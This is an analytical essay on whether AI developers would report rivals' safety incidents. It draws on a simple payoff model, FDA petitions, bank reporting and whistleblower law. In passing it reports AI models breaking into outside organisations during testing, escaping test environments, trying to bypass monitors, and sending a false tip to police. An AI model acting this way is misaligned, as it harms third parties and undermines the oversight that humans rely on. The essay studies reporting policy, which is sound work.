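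Governments may also respond to one company's failure by restricting all developers. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents in the summer of 2026, lawmakers from both parties and state law enforcement officials called for new scrutiny and regulation of the industry (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One company's disclosure can lead another to find incidents of its own. Anthropic found its three break-ins because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

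A company that reports a rival's incident probably has incidents of its own. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment or trying to bypass monitors. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes events from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the events caused no known harm. But many were still secret in late September, so if either company reported the other, it would have reason to fear a report in return.

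A company that builds its products on a rival's models would have to consider that it could lose access to them if it reported the rival. In 2025, according to Axios, Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf from its models because of reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic did this for commercial reasons, and no AI developer is known to have cut off a customer for reporting a safety incident.

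### A simple model

Suppose a company cares only about money and knows of a real incident at a rival. It will file a report if

q(g − h) − rL + mF > 0

The table explains the symbols and gives invented values for an example, with money in millions of dollars. Nobody has measured the real values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the receiving body acts on the report | 0.3 |
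| g | Gain from the rival's setback | 40 |
| h | Loss from restrictions on the whole industry | 30 |
| r | Chance that the rival identifies the reporter | 0.6 |
| L | Loss from retaliation | 20 |
| m | Chance that the authorities discover the company's silence | – |
| F | Fine for silence | – |

Without a fine, the report is worth 0.3 × (40 − 30) − 0.6 × 20 = 3 − 12 = −9 to the company. It therefore stays silent, even though the incident is real and it would gain more from the rival's setback than it would lose from the new rules.

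A fine changes the decision only if mF exceeds 9. If the authorities discovered one in ten failures to report, the fine would have to be more than $90 million. The New York and Illinois fines stop at $3 million, so if a legislature applied them to peer reports, the company in this example would stay silent even if the authorities discovered every failure to report.

Now suppose the two companies are competing for the same large customers, so g is 200. The report is worth 0.3 × 170 − 12, or +39, and the company files it even without a legal duty to. It would also file a weak report with only a one-in-ten chance of leading to action, because 0.1 × 170 − 12 is still +5. The law would then need a penalty for bad faith that averages more than 5. But a weak report can be honest, so the penalty should depend on what the company knew when it filed, not on whether the receiving body acted.

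Between these two cases is a range in which the company, acting in its own interest, separates strong reports from weak ones fairly well. With the other values unchanged and no fine, the strong report is worth filing once g passes 70, and the weak one only once g passes 150. At a g of 100, the company would therefore file only the strong report, but an expected fine of more than 5 for silence would make the weak one worth filing too. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by fining companies only for failing to report clear, specified events.

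The results are worse if industry-wide restrictions would harm the company more than its rival's setback would help it. With g at 20 and h still at 30, the strong report is worth −15 and the weak one −13. The company would then be most reluctant to report the incidents that governments are most likely to act on.

The loss h belongs in the calculation only if silence would avoid it. If a victim or an outside tester is about to reveal the incident anyway, the new rules may come whatever the company does. Setting h to zero in the first example raises the result from −9 to 0. A company that expects the news to come out therefore has less reason to stay silent, though its report is also less useful.

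### Rules that cost rivals more

Industry-wide rules hurt some companies more than others, and some companies may profit from them. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain why in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. They compare two ways of weakening a competitor. One is predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market and hopes to recover the money later. The other is to raise its rivals' costs, for example by persuading a government to adopt a product standard that those rivals find hard to meet.

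A leading company can benefit from raising its rivals' costs without having to lose money first or have more cash than they do. The rivals do not have to leave the market, because firms with higher costs produce less, which lets the leading company raise its price or market share immediately. A mandatory standard may cost the leading company almost nothing if its products already comply.

Salop and Scheffman show that a dominant firm surrounded by smaller ones profits from raising its rivals' costs if, at its existing output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $10 to the smaller firms' cost of serving one more customer, and the market price rises by $6 as they cut back. If the rule adds $2 to the dominant firm's average cost, that firm makes $4 more on each sale. The gain is smaller when customers are sensitive to price, because they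 buy less instead of paying more. In an industry that is hard to enter, a rule that raises everyone's costs can increase the industry's total profits.

In the reporting model, h can therefore be negative. A developer that already spends heavily on containment and monitoring might welcome a rule that forces its competitors to do the same. If it expects to gain 10 from the rule instead of losing 30, the first example becomes 0.3 × 50 − 12, or +3, and the company files its report. The incident is real and the new rule may be good, so a selfish motive does not make the report wrong. But the company also has a reason to describe its rival's failure as a danger that only its preferred rule can prevent.

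### Drug companies' petitions

Salop and Scheffman's paper is theoretical. Much of the evidence that companies use safety procedures this way comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act on a safety concern, and brand-name drug companies have often filed them against generic drugs, the cheaper copies that can be sold once a patent no longer blocks them.

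A brand-name drug typically loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share in the first year after a generic appears, according to Carrier and Wander's *Citizen Petitions* (2012). *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) notes that delaying the generic by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Carrier and Wander examined petitions filed with the FDA from 2001 to 2010. Brand-name companies filed 68 percent of them, and more than three-quarters of those targeted generics. The FDA denied 81 percent of all the petitions. Brand-name companies won 37 percent of their petitions against one another, but only 20 percent of those against generics. Their weaker petitions were concentrated on the competitors that threatened them most, which suggests that safety was not their only motive.

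In a 2016 article also called *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti studied petitions against pending generic applications from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92 percent of the petitions, and the FDA denied 92 percent. Suspiciously, 39 percent arrived within six months of a patent or another exclusive right expiring, and the FDA granted only 2 percent of these late petitions. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on Mirena, a contraceptive device, expired. An honest company might also wait until a generic was close to approval before objecting, but that would not explain why the late petitions failed so often.

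The FDA's own figures are less damning. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions of this kind resolved between 2008 and 2023. The agency denied 71 percent, partly granted 22 percent and fully granted 4 percent, so perhaps a quarter of the petitions contained at least one request that it accepted. Carrier and Minniti classify every decision as a grant or a denial, and apparently count most of the mixed ones as denials. A receiving body that assumed every competitor's report was baseless would miss some that deserved attention.

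Companies probably kept filing petitions that they usually lost because they profited from the time the FDA took to respond. Carrier and Wander calculate that a petition against a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL delayed it by 133 days and cost consumers $600 million. They put the delay for the sleeping pill Ambien at 1,225 days and the cost at $3.1 billion. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* recounts that the FTC sued another company, Shire ViroPharma, in 2017, alleging that it had filed 24 petitions and 22 other documents to protect a single drug.

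The reporting model includes a gain for the company only when the receiving body acts, so it needs another term to cover this behaviour. Let d be what the company gains from the review itself, through delay, bad publicity or legal costs for the rival. A report with no chance of success still benefits the company if d is larger than rL, which is 12 in the example. Screening out false reports at the end of a long investigation would not remove this incentive.

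In 2007 Congress set a deadline for the FDA to answer drug petitions, but the average number of petitions still rose from 27 a year to 34, and brand-name companies' petitions against generics rose from 9 to 16. The numbers fell much later, and the FDA received only four petitions covered by the law in fiscal year 2023. The FDA suggests that its 2019 guidance, in which it promised to refer petitions to the FTC if they were filed mainly for delay, may have helped. The law also makes the FDA put these petitions ahead of other matters, including petitions that raise important safety concerns, so competitors' complaints can delay work on more serious ones.

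AI developers have less opportunity than drug companies to profit from delaying a rival. A generic drug needs the FDA's approval before anyone can sell it, whereas the state AI incident laws do not require a developer to withdraw a model while an agency reviews a report. A competitor would benefit only from a suspension like Fable's or from customers leaving because of the publicity. If a government later required approval before each release, d could become much larger, and AI companies might behave more like drug companies.

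### When the other side can report back

A generic manufacturer usually has no equally damaging petition to file in return. Rival AI developers are more evenly matched, so international trade may be a closer comparison. Countries impose antidumping duties on imports they consider unfairly cheap, and an industry that asks for such a duty risks having foreign competitors ask their own government for one.

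Blonigen and Bown (2003), in *Antidumping and Retaliation Threats*, studied US cases from 1980 to 1998 and found that the threat of retaliatory foreign duties influenced which countries American industries named in their petitions. Bown (2005) found that a government was less likely to take an industry's complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) if the industry could retaliate directly with an antidumping case of its own. Bown speculates that such industries may prefer "vigilante justice" to litigation.

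These findings support the concern that companies may avoid reporting a rival that can hurt them, and that companies that have been hurt may retaliate privately instead of telling an authority. Trade duties are an imperfect comparison because a government decides whether to bring a WTO case, and it has diplomatic reasons for restraint that a company lacks.

Competitors report one another in some settings where retaliation is possible. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) describes how drug industries in many European countries enforce their own codes on advertising. In Switzerland, the association scienceindustries runs the national code. Reports from competitors began 31 of the 79 cases it handled under the code in 2025, and 29 of the 100 in 2024.

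The Swiss system probably keeps retaliation mild. The association mostly mediates, and in 2025 the companies accepted its assessment every time. But a complaint about an advertisement also threatens a company much less than a report that its model has broken into someone's computers. The Swiss figures show that rivals will complain to a shared body when the stakes are modest, but not whether they would report a disaster that might shut one of them down.

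### How mutual silence can last

A small group of AI developers will face one another for years, but the simple model treats each report as a single event. Each developer may come to expect that if it keeps quiet about the others, they will keep quiet about it. This can happen without any discussion or written agreement if each has seen a company face retaliation for reporting, or expects that one would.

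The threat works by making L larger. Suppose that a reported company responds by reporting the other's incidents every year from then on, at a cost of c a year. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next year, reduced further by the chance that the two companies will no longer be competing by then. The total loss is

L = δc + δ²c + δ³c + … = δc / (1 − δ)

If c is 10 and δ is 0.9, L is 90 instead of 20. Even with g at 200, a strong report is worth 0.3 × 170 − 0.6 × 90 = −3, so a company that would have reported its rival in a single encounter stays silent. If δ falls to 0.8, L falls to 40 and the report is worth +27. Silence is therefore most stable among companies that all expect to survive and care about profits several years away.

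A new entrant can disturb this arrangement. It has had less time to accumulate incidents, so the others have less to report about it. It also adds another suspect whenever someone files a confidential report. If that lowers r from 0.6 to 0.5, the result changes from −3 to +6. Trade law offers some evidence on newcomers. *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection* summarises three studies that found signs of retaliation when countries new to antidumping law began to use it, but notes that Blonigen and Bown's results fit better with threats that deter filing altogether. Newcomers may therefore lead companies to start reporting each other, but the reports may be retaliatory rather than honest.

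A public listing can have a similar effect. While a company is preparing to sell shares, a report might lower the price or delay the sale, which temporarily raises its rivals' g. Once listed, the company also has to tell investors about risks that matter to the value of their shares. Its rivals' promise of silence is worth less to it, since some of its problems will become public anyway.

Silence may also break down when one company gets far ahead. Restrictions on the most capable models would fall mainly on the leader, so its followers have less to fear from them. Setting h to zero in the −3 example again changes the result to +6. A follower that doubts it will survive also has a low δ, so it has little reason to protect a long truce. The leader may prefer to stay silent, because it gains little from a weak competitor's setback and would suffer most from new rules.

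Repeated contact between developers can also help safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that developers who work together become invested in one another's standards. He proposes that they share incidents and near misses directly, though fear of antitrust law may discourage them. He also cites a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A private warning could get a fault fixed faster than a report to a state office. But companies that rely on each other for warnings also have more to lose by reporting each other to the authorities, so closer cooperation might improve the information they share privately while reducing the number of official reports.

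### Evidence from AI developers

There is no direct evidence that an AI developer has knowingly kept quiet about a rival's safety incident or filed a false report about a rival. Either could have happened without outsiders noticing, because the state offices keep individual reports confidential. Internal messages or testimony from former staff might show whether a developer knew of a rival's incident and chose not to report it.

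Rivals have played little visible part in revealing incidents. In August, for instance, two independent testers reported more cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions by the two companies' models. Rivals could have been protecting one another. More simply, they may not have known about the incidents, and they had no duty to report them.

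Developers will accuse a competitor when they believe they are its victim. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of exchanges with its Claude models and of training their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic was protecting its own product, and the likely remedies would restrict the accused companies far more than Anthropic. In the terms of the model, g was large and h was small. Anthropic could also draw on its own account records.

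## False, trivial and strategic reports

If a law required developers to report rivals' incidents, some would probably comply in ways that defeat its purpose, and others would arrange to have nothing to report. The table describes five ways of gaming such a duty, using invented examples.

| Type of gaming | Invented example | Rule that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly false report | A developer edits its server logs so that a customer's software looks like a rival's agent breaking in, then reports the rival. | A penalty for knowing falsehood, and access to the original logs |
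| True but trivial report | A rival's agent opens one web page outside its permitted list and stops. The developer reports a loss of control. | A list of specific events that count |
| Flood filed to avoid blame | After a fine for silence, a developer reports all 4,000 automated visits in a month that might have come from rivals' agents. | Lower fines for honest omissions, and a trigger stricter than mere suspicion |
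| True report timed to do harm | A developer finds a rival's agent in its systems in March and reports it in September, the day before the rival sells shares. | A deadline that runs from discovery |
| Deliberate ignorance | A developer stops keeping the records that would show whose agents enter its systems. | A duty to keep records, and a rule that treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge |

Only false reports involve a lie, unlike trivial or strategic ones. The state AI laws' bans on false statements do not cover claims about a rival's models, so a legislature would have to extend those bans or rely on general laws against fraud and defamation.

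Trivial reports can look the same to the receiving body as a flood of reports that a company files to protect itself. A penalty for malice would not cover the flood, because the company may not care what happens to its rival. Deliberate ignorance is harder to prove. US courts often treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. But a company has no general duty to investigate its competitors, so a court would need evidence such as an order to delete records that the company used to keep.

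### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this imbalance can make the reports worthless.

In the model, a bank pays to examine each transaction and forms an imperfect impression of it. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which cannot convey how suspicious the transaction looked. The government investigates some transactions and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank did not report.

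In an invented example, 200 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are money laundering. The bank's impression of a transaction is right 80 percent of the time, so 160 of the laundering transactions look suspicious, and so do 160 of the 800 honest ones. The other 680 look clean, but 40 of them, or one in 17, are laundering. If the bank reports only what looks suspicious, half of its 320 reports are correct.

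Suppose a report costs $100 to file and the government uncovers the truth about one in ten unreported transactions. If the bank stays silent about a transaction that looks clean, its chance of a fine is 1/17 × 1/10, or 1 in 170. Once the fine exceeds $17,000, filing costs less than the expected fine, and the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. Only 20 percent of those reports are correct, which is no better than choosing transactions at random.

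The fine can also be too low. If it costs $50 to examine a transaction, the bank spends $50,000 on examining all of them and $32,000 on filing 320 reports. Those reports include 160 laundering cases, a tenth of which the government would have uncovered anyway, so the bank avoids 16 fines. These savings cover the $82,000 it spends only if each fine is at least $5,125. Between $5,125 and $17,000, the system works as intended. Above $17,000, prosecutions fall to the level they would have reached with no reports.

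Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate serious crimes more intensively, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught. If the government uncovered two in ten unreported transactions in the example, the upper limit would drop to $8,500. After an AI disaster, a legislature would probably want to increase both investigations and fines, which could push companies into defensive reporting.

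The complete collapse depends on assuming that a report cannot show how strong the suspicion is. But an AI developer could attach logs and state its confidence, and there are far fewer frontier developers than banks. Some dilution still seems likely if the law punishes silence heavily and lets companies report weak suspicions without penalty.

### What happened to bank reports

Takáts found that American data fit the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were becoming convinced they should file more reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. These national totals cannot show that excess reports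 caused the fall in prosecutions, since investigators' priorities also changed after the September 11 attacks.

The number of suspicious activity reports has kept rising, from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 20,000 of the 2025 reports, or 0.4 percent, named people under investigation in the five FBI programmes listed in the review. But investigators use the data. Suspicious activity reports and routine reports of large cash transactions were linked to 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime. About 12 percent of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year began with a bank filing, usually a suspicious activity report. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 90 percent said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN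 cautions that low response rates may limit the survey's findings.

Millions of reports can be useful because investigators can search them once they have a suspect. Authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. A weak report does little harm in a database, but it does more harm if an official has to read it within hours to decide whether a dangerous agent is still running. A receiving body for AI incidents could therefore store minor reports for later searches and reserve urgent review for a short list of serious events.

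A rise in reports is not enough to show that a reporting system has failed. Research on Italian banks is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers 2009 to 2012, after Italy began asking banks to judge risk themselves instead of applying standard criteria. It concludes that false alarms probably increased while missed cases decreased, though the second result was inferred from a model, not observed. It also cites a comparison by Unger and van Waarden in which over-reporting fell in the Netherlands and rose in the United States.

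FinCEN is now trying to reduce low-value reporting. In April 2026 it proposed new rules for banks' compliance programmes. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the agency acknowledged no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, described the changes to Congress in July, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026).

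AI developers have raised the same concern. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that overly broad definitions would bury the reports that need action. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company has already found the cause, and it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have an obvious interest in a narrow reporting duty. GovAI, by contrast, wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory. The Forum's position is more convincing for peer reports than for self-reports, because a developer can investigate its own near miss, while a competitor will often have to guess how close its rival came to causing harm.

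### How a penalty can remove true reports

A penalty for baseless reports can reduce gaming, but it can also deter companies that have a real incident to report. Suppose that developers have 100 suspicions about their rivals, of which 20 are correct. Without a penalty, they report half of the correct ones and 20 percent of the baseless ones. The table shows what the receiving body gets, first without a penalty and then with one that halves the number of baseless reports. In the last row, the penalty also cuts the reporting of correct suspicions from 50 to 30 percent.

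| Situation | True reports | Baseless reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| Penalty deters only baseless reports | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Penalty also deters honest reporters | 6 | 8 | 43% |

In the last row, the penalty raises the share of reports that are true from 38 to 43 percent, but the agency loses two in five of the true reports. An agency that judged the penalty by that share would consider this an improvement. It might not notice the loss, because it never sees the suspicions that companies keep to themselves. If honest reporting fell to 25 percent, the share would return to 38 percent, and the only benefit left would be a smaller workload.

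In the last row, the agency avoids eight baseless reports but loses four true ones. This is worthwhile only if a baseless report does more than half as much harm as a true report does good, counting both the agency's work and the damage to the wrongly accused company. That might be so for minor rule-breaking, but a true report about an agent that is still attacking other companies' computers is worth far more than avoiding several wasted inquiries.

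### Vexatious complaints in Australia

The best evidence on malicious reports comes from Australian health care. Ahpra, the health regulator, commissioned research from the University of Melbourne in 2017, after years of complaints from doctors about malicious notifications. Ahpra's *Vexatious notifications* defines a vexatious notification as one that lacks substance and is made with intent to cause the practitioner distress, detriment or harassment. This definition excludes honest mistakes and well-founded complaints made out of malice.

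Ahpra's *Vexing not vexatious* (2018) reports that researchers found less than 1 percent of complaints about health practitioners were vexatious, both in Australia and internationally. One of the researchers, Marie Bismark, thought under-reporting of well-founded concerns was likely a far greater problem, according to the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' *Tide of vexatious complaints non-existent*. The researchers also thought claims of a rampant problem relied largely on anecdotes from practitioners who had chosen to come forward, according to SBS's *Complaints against doctors rare*. They warned that protections against baseless complaints may discourage legitimate ones.

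The National Health Practitioner Ombudsman's *Review of Ahpra's Framework for identifying and managing vexatious notifications* (2024) found even fewer cases. From January 2021 to April 2022, Ahpra applied its procedure for suspected vexatious notifications 17 times, and the professional boards apparently upheld the suspicion in five cases, or 0.04 percent of the notifications closed in that period. The true number is probably higher, because Ahpra had not properly recorded every allegation of vexatiousness, and some of its staff were reluctant to use the label or preferred to close a case quickly. The Ombudsman still concluded that vexatious notifications are rare.

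Many practitioners disagreed, partly because they often called a notification vexatious if it was disruptive and inconvenient, whatever the notifier's motive. Some felt the regulator treated them as guilty until proven innocent. They also objected that a vexatious notification stayed on their record and could raise their insurance premiums. In the sample the Ombudsman examined, cases under the procedure took an average of 121 days. The Ombudsman found no unfair bias against practitioners in that sample, but agreed that the process should be faster. A Senate committee had earlier doubted whether Ahpra could reliably identify vexatious complaints, according to InSight+'s *Vexed problem of improper complaints*.

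The practitioners are right that a baseless complaint can hurt them even if it was made sincerely. But punishing sincere people would deter honest reports, so it would be better to reduce the damage an untested report does. The Ombudsman suggested that Ahpra normally hear from the practitioner before it opens an investigation, and recommended that it treat past vexatious notifications differently when it assesses a new one. Both ideas would suit AI incidents, except where a warning would give the reported developer time to destroy evidence.

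The figure of less than 1 percent probably does not apply to competitors. They have more to gain from a report than most patients do, as the drug companies' petitions to the FDA suggest. Even in health care, the Ombudsman saw evidence of competitive and retaliatory notifications, and recommended that Ahpra ask notifiers more clearly about their relationship to the practitioner and the outcome they want. A body that receives AI incident reports should ask every reporter the same two questions.

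### True reports filed to do harm

Ahpra's staff told the Ombudsman that notifications were especially hard to handle when the complaint had substance but the notifier seemed to want to harm the practitioner. American competition law has a test for a similar problem. It generally protects companies that ask a court or agency to act, even if they hope to hurt a competitor, unless the petition is a "sham".

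The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Film studios had sued a hotel operator that rented videodiscs to its guests, claiming that it infringed their copyright. The studios lost, and the operator argued that the lawsuit had been a sham meant to suppress competition. The Court required two things:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
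2. If it is, the court looks at the litigant's motive and asks whether the baseless lawsuit conceals an attempt to hurt a competitor through the process itself, instead of through its outcome.

The studios had reasonable grounds to sue, so their motive did not matter. The same test would protect a true report filed to do harm. The developer in the invented example that waited until the day before its rival's share sale to report would pass easily, because the break-in really happened.

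The test is right to protect that report. The receiving body needs to know about the break-in regardless of the reporter's motive, and a senior Ahpra official told RACGP that the regulator must manage any risk to patients even if a complaint is vexatious. Competitors almost always have some selfish reason to report each other, so if motive alone could make a true report unlawful, the reported developer would respond to every investigation by demanding the reporter's internal emails.

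The strongest argument for punishing the company for its September report is that it hid a danger for six months to increase the damage to its rival. A reporting deadline would address the delay without requiring proof of motive. The agency can act on the report and fine the company for filing it late. But the fine for reporting late should be well below the fine for never reporting, because otherwise a company that has missed the deadline has no reason to come forward.

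The sham test would also miss some reports that deserve punishment. The Court did not decide how far the protection covers fraud, so forged logs would need a separate rule. A company could make a weak report look reasonable by including one serious allegation. For a long series of filings, some federal appeals courts use a different test, which asks whether the company filed them as a policy, regardless of whether any had merit. That test would suit a developer that reported its rival every week.

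### Comparing the remedies

A knowledge threshold, which requires companies to report only what they actually know, reduces defensive reports because a company cannot break the law by staying silent about a suspicion. This threshold would rarely require reports of a rival's internal failures, however, so companies should remain free to report reasonable suspicions.

**Required evidence** shows the receiving body how strong a suspicion is, which banks cannot do in Takáts's model, and makes weak reports harder to file. In the bank example, doubling the cost of a report to $200 raises the upper limit for a safe fine from $17,000 to $34,000. Takáts suggests charging a fee for each report, perhaps returning the money to the industry, but a fee large enough to influence a leading AI developer would stop small companies from reporting. Requiring companies to attach the relevant logs and explain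 how they obtained them seems fairer. This requirement should not apply in full to emergencies or to employees who cannot safely copy documents.

**Early triage** discourages honest reporters least. Suppose a quick check takes a tenth as much work as a full investigation and removes three-quarters of the baseless reports, but also wrongly removes one in ten true ones. Of the 26 reports in the case without a penalty, 13 would remain, and nine of those (69 percent) would be true. Checking all 26 and investigating the remaining 13 would take as much work as 15.6 full investigations. The penalty that frightened honest reporters left 14 reports to investigate, but only six were true. Quick dismissals also reduce what a company can gain from the review itself. The result depends on the quality of the first check, which requires technical staff that a state emergency office may not have.

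Holding companies liable only for reports they know to be false protects those that make honest mistakes, but it also protects those that file accusations without caring whether they are true. A penalty could cover such indifference while still exempting ordinary carelessness. Honest companies would then have little to fear if they kept a record of why they believed their reports.

Denying the reporter **reward or publicity** removes part of the profit from a weak report. A law could forbid a company from advertising, while the case is open, that it has reported a rival. But the reporter may also be the victim, as Hugging Face was, and need to warn its customers. The receiving body also cannot prevent the reporter from gaining commercially if the rival's model is suspended.

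**Attention to repeat filers** is useful if the receiving body looks at how their reports turn out, not only at how many they file. The ten largest filers made about 45 percent of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), but some large institutions may file more because they handle more transactions. A short run of baseless reports is also weak evidence. If 38 percent of a company's reports are true on average, five independent reports in a row still have about a 9 percent chance of all being baseless. Such a run could justify closer questions about the next report, but not ignoring it.

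The most promising first law would require companies to report a few specified kinds of event with basic evidence, have the agency triage reports quickly, and penalize only lies and reckless accusations. Heavy fines for failing to report should wait until the agency knows how many reports it can handle.

### Reports written by AI agents

These remedies depend on a person deciding to file each report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting systems that AI agents could use as well as people. An agent that deals with another company's agent may be the first to notice a problem. But agents could write plausible reports much faster than officials could check them, and the state reporting channels are open to the public.

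Chan and colleagues also warn that anonymity lets one person create many fake identities to undermine a network. A developer could do this to make a single weak accusation look like the experience of hundreds of users. That would weaken one of the main benefits of accepting reports from many people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent from other sources. The receiving body should therefore give weight to independent evidence, such as logs from different companies, rather than to the number of reports.

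No AI developer is publicly known to have flooded a regulator with machine-written reports about a rival. But an Anthropic model has already sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A penalty for knowingly filing a false report would not fit a case like that, because no employee knew about the tip when the model sent it. A reporting law could require a named employee to check and approve every report a company files, and make the company responsible for any that its agents send without approval. Members of the public could confirm their identity to the receiving body without revealing it to the company they report.

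## Retaliation and the laws against it

A developer that learns who reported it can retaliate against the person who prepared the report or the company that filed it. It can sue the person, refuse to hire them, or press their employer to dismiss them. It can cut the company off from its models, cancel a contract, end a research partnership, sue, or file a report in return. The person's own employer may also retaliate, for instance if a report about an important supplier has put a contract at risk.

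Whistleblower laws mostly regulate how employers treat their own workers. They seldom restrict what a reported company can do to a worker it never employed, and they offer very little protection to a company that loses business because it filed a report.

AI workers already know that speaking up can cost them money. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law gave him little help.

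### Lawyers and nurses who reported colleagues

Courts in New York and Texas reached opposite results when law firms got rid of lawyers who had raised concerns about a colleague.

In *Wieder v. Skala* (New York, 1992), Howard Wieder, an associate at a law firm, had asked the firm to handle his purchase of an apartment. The colleague who took on the work neglected it and lied to him about it. Wieder pressed the partners to report the colleague to the disciplinary committee, as New York's professional rules required. They eventually reported him, and later fired Wieder.

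New York employers can generally dismiss people for any reason, but the state's highest court let Wieder sue for breach of contract. It reasoned that a law firm and its associates practise under the same professional rules, so the firm had implicitly promised not to stop him from obeying them. The court refused to create a broader right to sue for abusive dismissal and left that to the legislature.

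Few other workers benefit from this ruling. In *Sullivan v. Harnisch* (2012), the same court refused to extend it to a hedge fund's compliance officer who claimed the fund had fired him for objecting to his boss's share sales. AI engineers have no professional duty to report anyone, so *Wieder* probably wouldn't protect them unless a legislature adopted something like Sharma's licensing proposal.

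*Bohatch v. Butler & Binion* (Texas, 1998) concerned a partner rather than an employee. Colette Bohatch told her firm's managing partner that she suspected another partner of overbilling a client. The firm asked the client, which considered the bills reasonable. The firm then told Bohatch to look for other work, reduced her share of the profits and finally expelled her.

The Supreme Court of Texas held that the expulsion did not breach the duties partners owe one another. The court reasoned that partners have to trust each other, and that an accusation can destroy that trust even if the accuser is honest. Bohatch recovered about $35,000 in unpaid profits and her legal fees, but nothing for the expulsion itself. The dissenting judges worried that the decision would lead lawyers to put their firm's interests above their ethical duties. The majority's reasoning is harsh on someone who reports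 in good faith and turns out to be wrong. A company that sees only part of a rival's incident will often be in that position.

Two nurses in Winkler County, Texas, suffered much worse. In 2009 Anne Mitchell and Vickilyn Galle sent the Texas Medical Board an anonymous complaint about a doctor at their hospital. The doctor went to the county sheriff, his friend and patient. The sheriff worked out who had written the letter, and prosecutors charged both women with misuse of official information, a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison. The hospital fired them.

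Prosecutors dropped the case against Galle shortly before trial, and a jury acquitted Mitchell in February 2010 after less than an hour. The nurses later settled a civil suit for $750,000. Courts eventually convicted the sheriff and the county attorney, and the doctor pleaded guilty to retaliation. But by the time Mitchell was acquitted, the nurses had been out of their jobs for about eight months. A law against retaliation by employers alone would have covered their dismissal but not their prosecution.

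### Whom the AI whistleblower laws protect

The table shows what protection three existing laws and one pending bill would give an employee of company A who reports an incident at company B.

| Law | Employee, against A | Employee, against B | Company A, against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower section | No | No | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes, if B may have broken a law | No | No |
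| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if B may have breached the AI Act | Yes, if the employee dealt with B through work | Only through an individual who reported |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Yes, for an "AI violation" or security vulnerability | Only if B is a former employer | No |

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the California Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, the section forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger must come from "the frontier developer's activities", and the violation must be the developer's own. The section would therefore not protect a safety engineer at company A who warned the state about company B.

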